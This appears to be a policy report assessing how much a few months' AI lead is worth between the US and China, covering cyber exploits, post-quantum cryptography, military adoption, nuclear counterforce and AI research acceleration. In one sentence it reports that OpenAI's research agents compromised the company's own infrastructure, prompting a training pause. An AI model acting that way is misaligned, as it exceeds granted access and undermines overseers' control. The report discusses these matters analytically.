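AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On the longer network attack, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI trusts the longer test less because there were fewer simulated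 networks than short tasks. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3. The gap may not have widened since AISI's estimate, because the two organisations use different tests. GLM-5.3 was released in August, and six to seven months earlier is January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview launched. On this evidence, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by mid-October, more than six months after its launch. A Chinese company or agency might have had a better model that it kept private.

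The window could last much longer than the usual gap. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old trend, so a follower that stayed four to seven months behind that trend would match it after 11 to 14 months, between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3's rapid gains suggest that followers can also make jumps and catch up sooner. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump.

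Attackers don't have to wait for open models to match the strongest ones. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) found that users of Russian-language forums were discussing GLM-5.2 as a hacking tool in June. In August, researchers reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* by Uren (2026) argues that restricting American models no longer keeps such abilities from hostile users. Given the July results, that claim is too strong for the hardest exploits, but it fits attacks on poorly defended targets.

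### What defenders did with the time

An early start helps defenders only if they patch their software before attackers get a comparable model. Companies that repair their own code, such as Mozilla, have done well. Business customers using Anthropic's security tool, which ran on a weaker model than Mythos Preview, patched over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after the tool launched. Open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, have done much worse. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to them, and they had patched 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 reported flaws of all severities and 97 known patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

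By September, projects had fixed 202 of the flaws, or 0.8% of Anthropic's total count, according to the security firm VulnCheck. That percentage understates progress because the total includes many findings that nobody had yet checked. Anthropic also says that it misses some patches that developers release without an announcement. But recorded fixes had risen by only about 30 a month since May. At that rate, projects would need nearly six years to fix the roughly 2,100 remaining flaws that Anthropic had reported, so a six-month lead, though plenty for Mozilla, is far too short for them.

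Patches can also help attackers, because a published fix shows that a flaw existed and users take time to install it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it produced working exploits for eight of the flaws they fixed. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000. A follower's model that couldn't find a flaw by itself may still be able to exploit it once the leader's fix is public. Users also have to update more often if the leader finds and fixes flaws faster.

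Defenders can keep much of what they gain from a lead in AI after the lead is gone, because a fix continues to protect everyone who has installed it. Attackers using Chinese models in 2027 will not be able to exploit the flaws that Mozilla removed in April 2026, except against people who never updated. New code will bring new flaws, but developers can check it with the same models before they release it. Attackers can also keep much of what they gain, since they still have the files they stole and may keep their access to a system after the developer fixes the original flaw.

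### If a Chinese laboratory had been first

Anthropic feared that if China had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst described the American lead similarly, writing that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun.

Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla later found 271 with a stronger model. If China had developed such a model first and kept it secret, American defenders would have gone on using models like Opus 4.6, and China might have known of about 250 flaws in one program that Americans did not. That estimate is probably too high, because Mozilla's second search may have been more thorough, and many flaws are no use to an attacker on their own.

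China also had skilled hackers already. Anthropic names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks that have threatened civilian and military infrastructure. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, but said it had not found entirely new classes of flaw. For a government with elite researchers of its own, such a model mainly adds speed and volume, though these gains can be large. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) in under three weeks. The extra volume would probably matter most to hospitals, water companies and local governments, which a foreign agency might not previously have thought worth an expert's time.

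The harm would also depend on what the Chinese laboratory did with its findings. Z.ai says that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, some in Linux and in widely used VMware products, and it has offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Americans benefit when developers fix those flaws. But Z.ai was behind the frontier when it made the offer, and Beijing might not let a laboratory in the lead be so open.

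The American government does not automatically share an American company's lead. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified systems, had teams using Mythos to test defences. In June, Defense One reported that, according to an official, those teams no longer had access because their authority to use the model came through Project Glasswing.

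### The weaknesses in encryption

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also urged operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

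Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the post-quantum standards. The companies have not said which systems are at risk. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Both methods are widely used on the internet. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts as saying there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. The laboratories believe they could plausibly crack it with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow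 down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

A lead works differently here, because nobody can patch a message that a rival has already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. Suppose an American embassy sends a message in January 2027 that must stay secret for ten years, and China records it. If the embassy changes its encryption in June and China learns to break the old kind in 2028, China can read the January message about nine years too early. The change protects only later messages, so if an early warning brings it forward by a month, one more month of messages stays safe. If China had found the weaknesses first and kept quiet, the United States would have had no warning and no new reason to hurry.

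American officials also feared that China could steal the labs' work. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause their cryptography research, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The New York Times reported that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

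Several experts think a pause would be a mistake. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that attempts to break encryption make it stronger (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). The companies cited her view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian (2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*) agrees that stopping the laboratories would be unwise and wouldn't work. He also wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly.

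A pause makes sense if China is more likely to steal the discoveries than to make them itself. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is evidence for Goldwasser's side, since a third laboratory with a similar model could probably do the same. But both companies had models ahead of anything China had published, so theft could still have saved a Chinese laboratory months. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their best models and kept their methods secret. These steps guard against theft while still letting the companies try to find the next weakness first.

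Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new encryption by mid-2027. Talks with the government had been under way since the summer of 2026. If the cyber estimates apply to this kind of mathematics at all, a Chinese laboratory four to seven months behind could therefore make the same discoveries before the move is complete. The laboratory would then need the computing power to use those discoveries, so the American lead in compute may protect American secrets for longer than the lead in models.

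## What is a lead worth to armed forces and to nuclear deterrence?

A lead of a few months in AI is worth less to a tank brigade than to a cyber unit. Hackers can use a better model on the day they get it, but before most soldiers can use it, someone has to test it, connect it to sensors and weapons, and teach people when to trust it. Some analysts think a country with much better AI could one day find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them, which would make falling behind far more dangerous than it is now.

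### What armies use AI for now

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran. They used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan which aircraft and weapons to send together, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Armies have also used AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela. The Iran war is poor evidence of what a few months' lead in AI is worth, because the United States was far stronger than Iran in almost everything else.

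The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform gives defence staff access to commercial models. About six months after its launch it had 1.7 million active users, more than 42% of the defence workforce, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026). Users had built 100,000 custom agents and processed 11 million documents. The article's author, Joshua Marcuse, works for Google, which supplies models to the platform. He describes the pace of adoption as unprecedented, but users had processed only about six and a half documents each, or roughly one a month. That figure understates use, because people can also ask a model questions without giving it a document, but it suggests that many of them use the platform lightly.

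Some of the most effective military AI is much simpler than a frontier model. Russian jamming cuts the radio link between a Ukrainian drone and its pilot, often just before the drone reaches its target. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes Ukraine's solution, in which the pilot marks the target on the video before the drone comes within range of the jammers, and a small image model then tracks that patch of pixels and steers the drone into the target. Expensive weapons have used this technique since the 1970s, and Ukraine gained its advantage by putting it on cheap drones.

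China's army, the People's Liberation Army, also treats putting AI to use as the hard part. *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) identifies integration as the key to the army's goal of "intelligentization". The army has also turned to commercial models. The Cipher Brief cites an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, which found that DeepSeek had become part of the army's effort to modernise its health care. Health care is very different from choosing targets, but China also has unreleased models, so outsiders can't tell how good its best military AI is.

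### Weeks or years?

Anthropic expects governments to field new AI abilities in "weeks, not years", and this is right for some kinds of system. For others, The Cipher Brief is right that armed forces need years to absorb AI, which is why it calls the current American lead "effectively meaningless" in military terms.

The military's use of AI for office and planning work supports Anthropic's position. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil 54 days after the order to build it. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the military and the public on the same day, 19 May 2026, which CNAS calls unprecedented. For office and planning work, the Pentagon can start using a new model before a rival has one as good.

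Certification alone can take the American military more than a year. Most military AI also needs a network connection, which an enemy will try to cut. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, so nobody can build them into a weapon or a sensor. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises American forces to assume that connections will be poor or absent in most future operations. In March 2026 the army announced a project to develop AI for such conditions, but it was still at an early stage in June. A model that runs aboard a drone must also be small, so a lead in the largest models helps only indirectly, for example by producing better small ones.

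Hardware takes longer still. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale expects a new class of submarine to take at least five to seven years even if very advanced AI does nearly all the design work. He expects satellites to take at least a year or two.

| System | What sets the pace | Time to field |
|---|---|---|
| Office and planning software | Security approval and cloud capacity | Same day to about two months |
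| Cyber tools | Access to the model | Days to weeks |
| AI aboard drones and other weapons | Testing, certification, small chips | Often more than a year |
| New satellites | Manufacture and launch | At least 1 to 2 years |
| New submarines | Shipyards | At least 5 to 7 years |

A delay that both armies share doesn't cancel a lead, but an army can lose the benefit of its country's lead if it adopts new models more slowly than its rival or happens to have updated less recently. Suppose each army replaces the model in its targeting system every two years with the best its country then has, on a schedule unrelated to its rival's. If one country's models are six months ahead, the other country's army will still have the better model about 28% of the time, because it updated more recently. The figure falls to about 13% with yearly updates and to zero with updates at least every six months, so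 an army has to update often to get the full benefit of a short lead.

Money and politics can also cause delays. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy stating that moving too slowly on AI was now riskier than moving imperfectly, but The Cipher Brief reports that the budget did not reflect this. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks. When it later refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. During such a dispute, American forces may have to use the second-best American model.

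Many of the people who know the Pentagon best think that adopting AI matters more than having the best models. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use if "your jaw is wired shut". Grossman and Goldman, one of whom works at the NSA, argue that an army needs only a model good enough to put into service, not the latest one. They also point out that good training data about war is scarce. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, want the military to build tougher networks, buy more computing power and teach its officers about AI. Those changes take years, and a better model from Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't speed them up much.

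### Quality against quantity

A better model may also matter less in battle than it seems to. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes an example from a RAND study of AI and future warfare in which an air force with 300 autonomous fighters loses to one with 950 cheaper drones, even though the fighters can kill nine enemy aircraft for every one lost.

The figures fit Lanchester's square law, a model of combat from the First World War. It calculates a force's strength by multiplying the effectiveness of each aircraft by the square of the number of aircraft. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. The fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 1 × 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

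Suppose better AI made each fighter twice as effective. Matching the fighters would then take about 1,270 drones instead of 900. A country behind in AI could therefore make up for a doubling in quality by building only 41% more aircraft, which China may find easier than the United States would. However, the law assumes that every aircraft can shoot at every enemy, which real battles rarely allow. Better AI might let a small force choose its fights and avoid facing the whole swarm at once. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) still recommends that the American military use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, in which junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders.

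Production also limits what AGI could do in a long war. Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that when equal opponents fight, firepower is so heavy that no weapon survives for long. Even an army commanded by AGI would need a constant supply of new drones and vehicles, and could fight only as fast as its factories replaced the ones it lost.

### Wonder weapons

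A decisive strategic advantage is superiority so great that its holder could dominate all its rivals. None of the uses above comes close to providing one. AI would do so only if it produced something that rivals could neither survive nor copy in time.

Jim Mitre of RAND calls this the problem of the "wonder weapon". In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a laboratory's next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. His example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would completely disable the enemy's ability to strike back in cyberspace. Such an attack would need the shortest lead of any candidate, because nobody has to build anything. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*,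 Sulmeyer (2026) thinks a shortage of experts is the main reason cyber operations have not had strategic effects, and AI could end that shortage.

But an attacker would have to reach every important system at once. Some of them are not connected to the internet, and Weisiger sees no reliable way for even an AGI to reach those. He also notes that Russia has had every reason to use all its cyber weapons against Ukraine, yet has not disabled Ukrainian society. The attacker could not rehearse safely, because a test that the defenders noticed would show them what to fix.

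A lead in AI might also help an army plan better. Pruet and colleagues describe operations that contain traps, moves that look good until several decisions later. Suppose one army's AI can plan eight decisions ahead and its rival's only six. The first army can set a trap that closes at the seventh decision, and the second army's AI won't detect it. Improving that AI from four decisions to six would not help against this trap, but improving it from six to seven would let the army avoid it. A small lead could therefore matter a great deal at some times and hardly at all at others.

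Weisiger replies that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. In rock, paper, scissors, even a perfect player loses a third of the time against someone who chooses at random. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a deception, and if the French and British had seen through it, they could have cut off the attacking army. A superhuman planner might have found the best gamble available, but it could still have failed.

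The remaining candidates come from faster research. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so that by 2040 the field has made a century of progress. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles for decades. Before the last one went on its first patrol, sensors would be 50 years ahead of what the navy expected at the end of that submarine's life. This scenario has the most serious consequences, because submarines are the hardest part of the nuclear force to find.

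### Could a leader disarm a nuclear rival?

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. An interview by Rodriguez, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, covers three ways an attacker could remove that capability: destroying all the enemy's weapons at once, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or shooting down whatever the enemy launched.

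All three have been too difficult or too expensive. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks AI could make them affordable by the mid-2030s. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) summarizes his argument that AI doing most of the design, engineering and paperwork would let the leader build known technologies in huge numbers. This wouldn't require superintelligence or a new kind of weapon. Only the United States and China could plausibly try, and he is very uncertain which of them will be ahead.

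**Striking before the enemy can react.** The main nuclear powers can launch missiles on warning, before the attacker's warheads land. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China. Missiles fired on a low path from submarines near the coast could arrive in about ten minutes, while the enemy's leaders would probably need at least fifteen to understand the warning and give an order. Pimpale considers this the step that depends least on AI, because the weapons already exist and the hard part is coordinating a vast operation for months without a leak.

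**Finding submarines.** A moving submarine can leave a faint wake that radar satellites may detect. Satellite lasers can reach depths of about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow each submarine. None of these methods is enough alone, and clouds, sea ice and noise defeat some of them, so the attacker would have to combine them. Much of that work is software, which AI is good at. Pimpale thinks a country with a sufficient lead in AI could build the system in two to four years.

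The United States could probably locate most Soviet missile submarines in the mid-1980s, but it has probably lost that ability as submarines have become quieter. Experts disagree about whether new technology favours the submarines or the forces hunting them. Pimpale cites Lieber and Press, who argued in 2017 that it would help the hunters, and Stefanick, who concluded in 2025 that the submarines had more to gain over the next 20 years.

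**Finding mobile launchers.** Russia and China keep some missiles on trucks, which can scatter along roads in a crisis. Radar satellites can already detect objects the size of a truck, and the United States plans to begin launching a satellite constellation in 2028 to track moving vehicles, so this step needs no lead in AI. But within weeks or months, the defender can build decoys or hide its trucks in tunnels of metal mesh and cloth. The United States has no such launchers, so a Chinese attacker could skip this step.

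A more accurate missile can destroy a silo with a much smaller warhead. A 1986 study estimated that strikes on American missile silos with large warheads would kill between 2.2 and 14.9 million people through fallout. Pimpale thinks very accurate, very small warheads could reduce the deaths to tens of thousands. He expects AI to help, because much of the work on guidance is software, but gives no timetable. Such precision would be dangerous partly because it would make a first strike easier for a leader to consider.

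An attacker would probably miss some US nuclear forces. The United States normally keeps eight or nine missile submarines at sea. If China had a 95% chance of finding each of eight submarines, it would have only a 66% chance of finding them all. Even at 99% each, there would be about an 8% chance of missing at least one, and a single submarine can carry 80 or more warheads.

The United States now has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Firing four at one warhead would stop it about 96% of the time, so 44 are enough for 11 warheads. An attempt to stop all 80 warheads would need nine interceptors for each, or 720 in total, to have at least a 90% chance of success. Those would cost about $50 billion at today's price, which Pimpale puts at about $70 million each, or about $2 billion at the $3 million he thinks AI could make possible. He also imagines 100,000 small interceptors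 in orbit for around $20 billion, and allows three to five years to build an effective defence. These odds assume that interceptors fail independently, but a decoy good enough to fool one might fool all nine.

### How long would the lead have to last?

Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead could develop a usable first-strike capability in two to five years. He does not say how many months that lead would have to be, but his estimates for each step give a rough idea of its length.

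| Step | Time to build | Lead in AI needed |
|---|---|---|
| Beat launch on warning | Mostly existing weapons | Little or none |
| Find submarines | 2 to 4 years | Large, and kept until the system works |
| Find mobile launchers | First American satellites due in 2028 | None, but hiding the trucks takes only months |
| Strike more precisely | No estimate | Probably modest, since much of the work is software |
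| Stop surviving missiles | 3 to 5 years | Large, and kept for the whole period |

Suppose the leader needs four years to build everything. A follower six months behind will have the same AI for the last three and a half of those years, and can use it to make cheaper missiles, better decoys and quieter submarines. On this reasoning, the lead has to last roughly as long as the building programme, two to five years, so that the follower doesn't get the AI until the leader has finished. The present gap of three to eight months is far too short. Even the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's better scenario for 2028 would at most reach the bottom of that range.

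Pimpale's example of costs supports the same conclusion. He supposes that a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so each dollar the follower spends on missiles forces the leader to spend ten. He then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, which reverses the ratio. But that is a hundredfold saving, and he forecasts savings of about tenfold. A tenfold saving would cut the interceptor's cost to $1 million, the same as the missile's. If the follower got the same saving six months later, its missile would cost $100,000 and the ratio would again be ten to one against the leader.

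Even a tenfold saving is ambitious. At two American rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examined, research and administration made up 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the companies would also have to cut the cost of making and launching the rockets by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale argues that the price of bought-in parts also includes a lot of engineering labour. A sensor that sells for over $100,000 may contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components. But he says he doesn't know how far AI can help with mass production, because much of what makes a factory work isn't written down.

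A shorter lead could be dangerous because submarines are slow to replace. If the attacker can build its sensors in two to four years and the defender needs five to seven to build better submarines, the defender could face a gap of at least a year even if both countries had equally good AI. It would have to fill that gap with quicker measures, such as changing patrol routes or using decoys. A follower that is slow to apply AI to its nuclear forces is also further behind than the gap between the two countries' models, so slow American procurement would add to any Chinese lead.

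### Why deterrence may hold

The sceptics' main argument is that an attacker has to succeed almost completely, because the defender can retaliate with only a few surviving warheads. One warhead on a large city would be a disaster that few leaders would risk. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine a rational government attempting a disarming strike as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find. Pimpale's plan faces the same objection, because it depends on a missile defence that works on its first real use, and its builders could never fully test it against the weapons it would have to stop.

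AI also helps the side that is hiding. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects AI to speed up an old contest in which each new way of finding things leads to a new way of concealing them. Autonomous underwater vehicles could imitate the sound and movement of missile submarines, so that an attacker tracking 40 apparent submarines wouldn't know which eight were real. AI could also insert false images into satellite feeds. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that many ways to hide a mobile missile are simple, and that decoys cost less than interceptors. Both sides in Ukraine have used nets against drones that cost far more than the nets.

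The leading country might not know that it had won the contest between finding and hiding. The Modern War Institute thinks that decisive leads in this contest may be brief and hard to assess while they last. If the navy reported that it had found every Chinese submarine, the president could not check the claim without attacking. The report would look just as good if the navy had mistaken Chinese decoys for submarines.

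Trying could still do harm. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, warn that better tracking could weaken deterrence and start an arms race. Governments respond to what they fear a rival will be able to do, so they would act years before the rival had the capability. They could build more weapons, prepare to launch on warning, or attack the leader's data centres. China's arsenal has already grown from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, by Pentagon estimates that Pimpale cites, and may reach 1,000 by 2030. More warheads make a disarming strike harder, but forces on higher alert are more likely to start a war by accident.

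Arms control could limit the danger, but a lead also affects the chances of reaching an agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that Beijing was willing to talk about AI because the United States was ahead. Pimpale thinks a country with a large lead would have little reason to accept limits on it. If both are right, a modest lead helps in negotiations, but a very large one may remove the leader's interest in a treaty.

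### A month's lead now and later

With today's models, a month's lead is worth something to planners and intelligence analysts, who can start using a new model at once. GenAI.mil took 54 days to launch, so a month was more than half that time. A month is about 2% of a four-year weapons programme, too little to notice among ordinary delays.

Stronger models would raise both figures, though not equally. Faster research would produce more progress each month, but the armed forces would receive it as designs and still need factories, shipyards and rockets to turn those into weapons. If AI also shortened a four-year building programme to one year, a month would be about 8% of the programme. Better software would reach the troops much sooner, so a month's lead would gain value first in cyber operations, intelligence and the control of drones they already own.

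The value of a lead also depends on whether new abilities arrive gradually or suddenly. Pruet and colleagues consider this distinction important for the risk of war. A month in which only one country's AI could disable an air defence network might be worth more to that country than its previous five years in the lead.

Nuclear weapons limit the value of a lead as long as some would survive an attack. They deter threats to a great power's existence, but Weisiger points out that great powers also fight over lesser interests. A country whose AI could win a battle at sea or defeat another country's air defences might gain a great deal from a one-month lead, even though it could never risk a nuclear war.

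## Does a lead widen by itself or wear away?

Since 2023 American models have led Chinese ones by about seven months on average, even though both countries' models have improved greatly. The follower keeps up partly by copying. It can train on the leader's outputs, read published research and download open models. It can also use chips in other countries. The leader, meanwhile, can use its better AI for research, learn from its customers and spend its income on more compute. Researchers have begun to measure some of these forces but can still only guess at others.

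### How the follower catches up

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, saves compute because finding good answers takes a lot of it, and the stronger model has already found them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to offset American limits on their access to chips.

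A developer that only copied the leader's models could come close to the leader but would be unlikely to pass it. Outsiders can't distil a model while its developer keeps it private, so the follower starts late and then needs time to collect answers and train on them. The follower also learns only what the answers reveal, and the leader can limit this by hiding its model's reasoning, refusing some requests and closing suspicious accounts. Distillation probably helps most when the gap is large, because a follower that is further behind has more to learn from each answer.

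Chinese developers also use American chips that export controls were meant to keep from them. Smugglers bring some into China, and Chinese companies rent others remotely in data centres in third countries. By November 2026, new American rules on overseas data centres and OpenAI's and Anthropic's tighter blocks on distillation were delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and other flagship models, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases, usually six months, to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

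The effect on Moonshot would depend on how much each release improved. If each improved twice as much as usual, the company would progress as fast as before, but its newest major model would be six months old on average instead of three. If each improved only as much as usual, Moonshot would progress at half speed and fall another six months behind every year. Either way, Moonshot clearly benefits a lot from foreign computing. However, Chinese companies have an interest in blaming Washington for delays. Both curbs also tightened at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which one mattered more.

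Published research is becoming less useful to followers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier laboratories are disclosing less, even as open-weight models have become more competitive than ever. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had also limited Claude's help with building rival frontier models. Willison (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, who objected that this would increase the imbalance of power.

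Open weights still spread ability quickly. A Chinese laboratory that downloads the best Chinese model doesn't have to repeat the work that went into it, so the whole country can advance at close to the pace of its best developer. But Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from open-sourcing their best models, which would make it harder for them to build on one another's work.

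### How much does AI speed up AI research?

AI research feedback, the use of AI to speed up the development of better AI, may be the leader's greatest advantage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks both productivity figures overstate the real gain. It also gives each new model the same test of making a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

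Kwa (2026), of METR, estimates that writing eight times as much code with AI raises researchers' overall output to roughly 2.5 times its old level. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their output under a standard economic model rises to 8 to the power 0.5, or 2.8 times the old level. AI may also write longer code to do the same job, and allowing for that lowers the 2.8 to about 2.

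Researchers also need compute for their experiments, and faster coding doesn't give them more of it. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, in which the speed of research is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If labour gets 2.8 times as much done and compute stays the same, research goes about 1.8 times as fast.

METR reached a similar figure with a different method. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal test results, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On those estimates, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026)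 reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Some of Anthropic's progress may have been catching up with its American rivals, which would make its progress look faster than the frontier's. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers.

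Public evidence from outside the laboratories is mixed. In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reported that people were finding software vulnerabilities much faster than before and mathematical results somewhat faster. It found no dramatic acceleration in finding optimisations, which is probably closer to AI research than the other two are. But laboratories may be keeping their own optimisations secret.

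Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross it. By early November, the company warned in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's findings show the company has already met it.

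The need for human help still slows the process in places. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using coding agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. Safety problems can also slow the leader. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. The leader usually runs into such problems first, so followers can learn from its mistakes.

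### Does a faster leader pull away?

Faster research doesn't automatically put a follower further behind in time, even when it widens the gap in capability. If progress speeds up from 14 points a year to 28 and then 56, a follower that goes through each speed-up six months later stays six months behind, while the gap grows from 7 points to 14 and then 28. The delay grows only if the leader has some other advantage.

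The most obvious reason the lead could widen by itself is compute. In Greenblatt's formula, if both countries had equal labour, the roughly sevenfold American advantage in computing capacity would make American research 2.4 times as fast (7 to the power 0.45). Chinese laboratories would then fall another seven months behind every year.

They haven't, so something has made up for most of that disadvantage. Copying is a likely reason, but American compute also counts for less than the total suggests, because rival companies keep their results from one another and repeat the same experiments, and much of the capacity goes to serving customers. The formula is only a rough guess, but the calculation suggests that the lead could grow by several months a year if the United States blocked most of the ways China catches up.

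A leader can also learn from its customers, who show it where its models fail and which tasks they find useful. That should help most with long tasks that are hard to imitate in a laboratory, but no one has a good measurement of how much it speeds up progress.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about 2% of American GDP. Some of that money comes from their advertising, shopping and software businesses, so a lead in AI pays for only part of the next round of data centres.

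### When a lead feeds on itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published in February 2026, Tobias Sytsma of RAND combined these forces in a model. The title refers to a state in which economic feedback makes a leader's advantage grow until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The advantage is in income, and a country that has it might still be unable to coerce its rival.

The model has a leader and a follower, and its AI can do everything a human worker can. It tracks three gaps between the two countries:

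- *x*, the gap in technology, or how good each country's AI is
- *z*, the gap in deployment, or how much work each economy gets from AI
- *h*, the gap in hardware, or how much computing capacity each has to run it.

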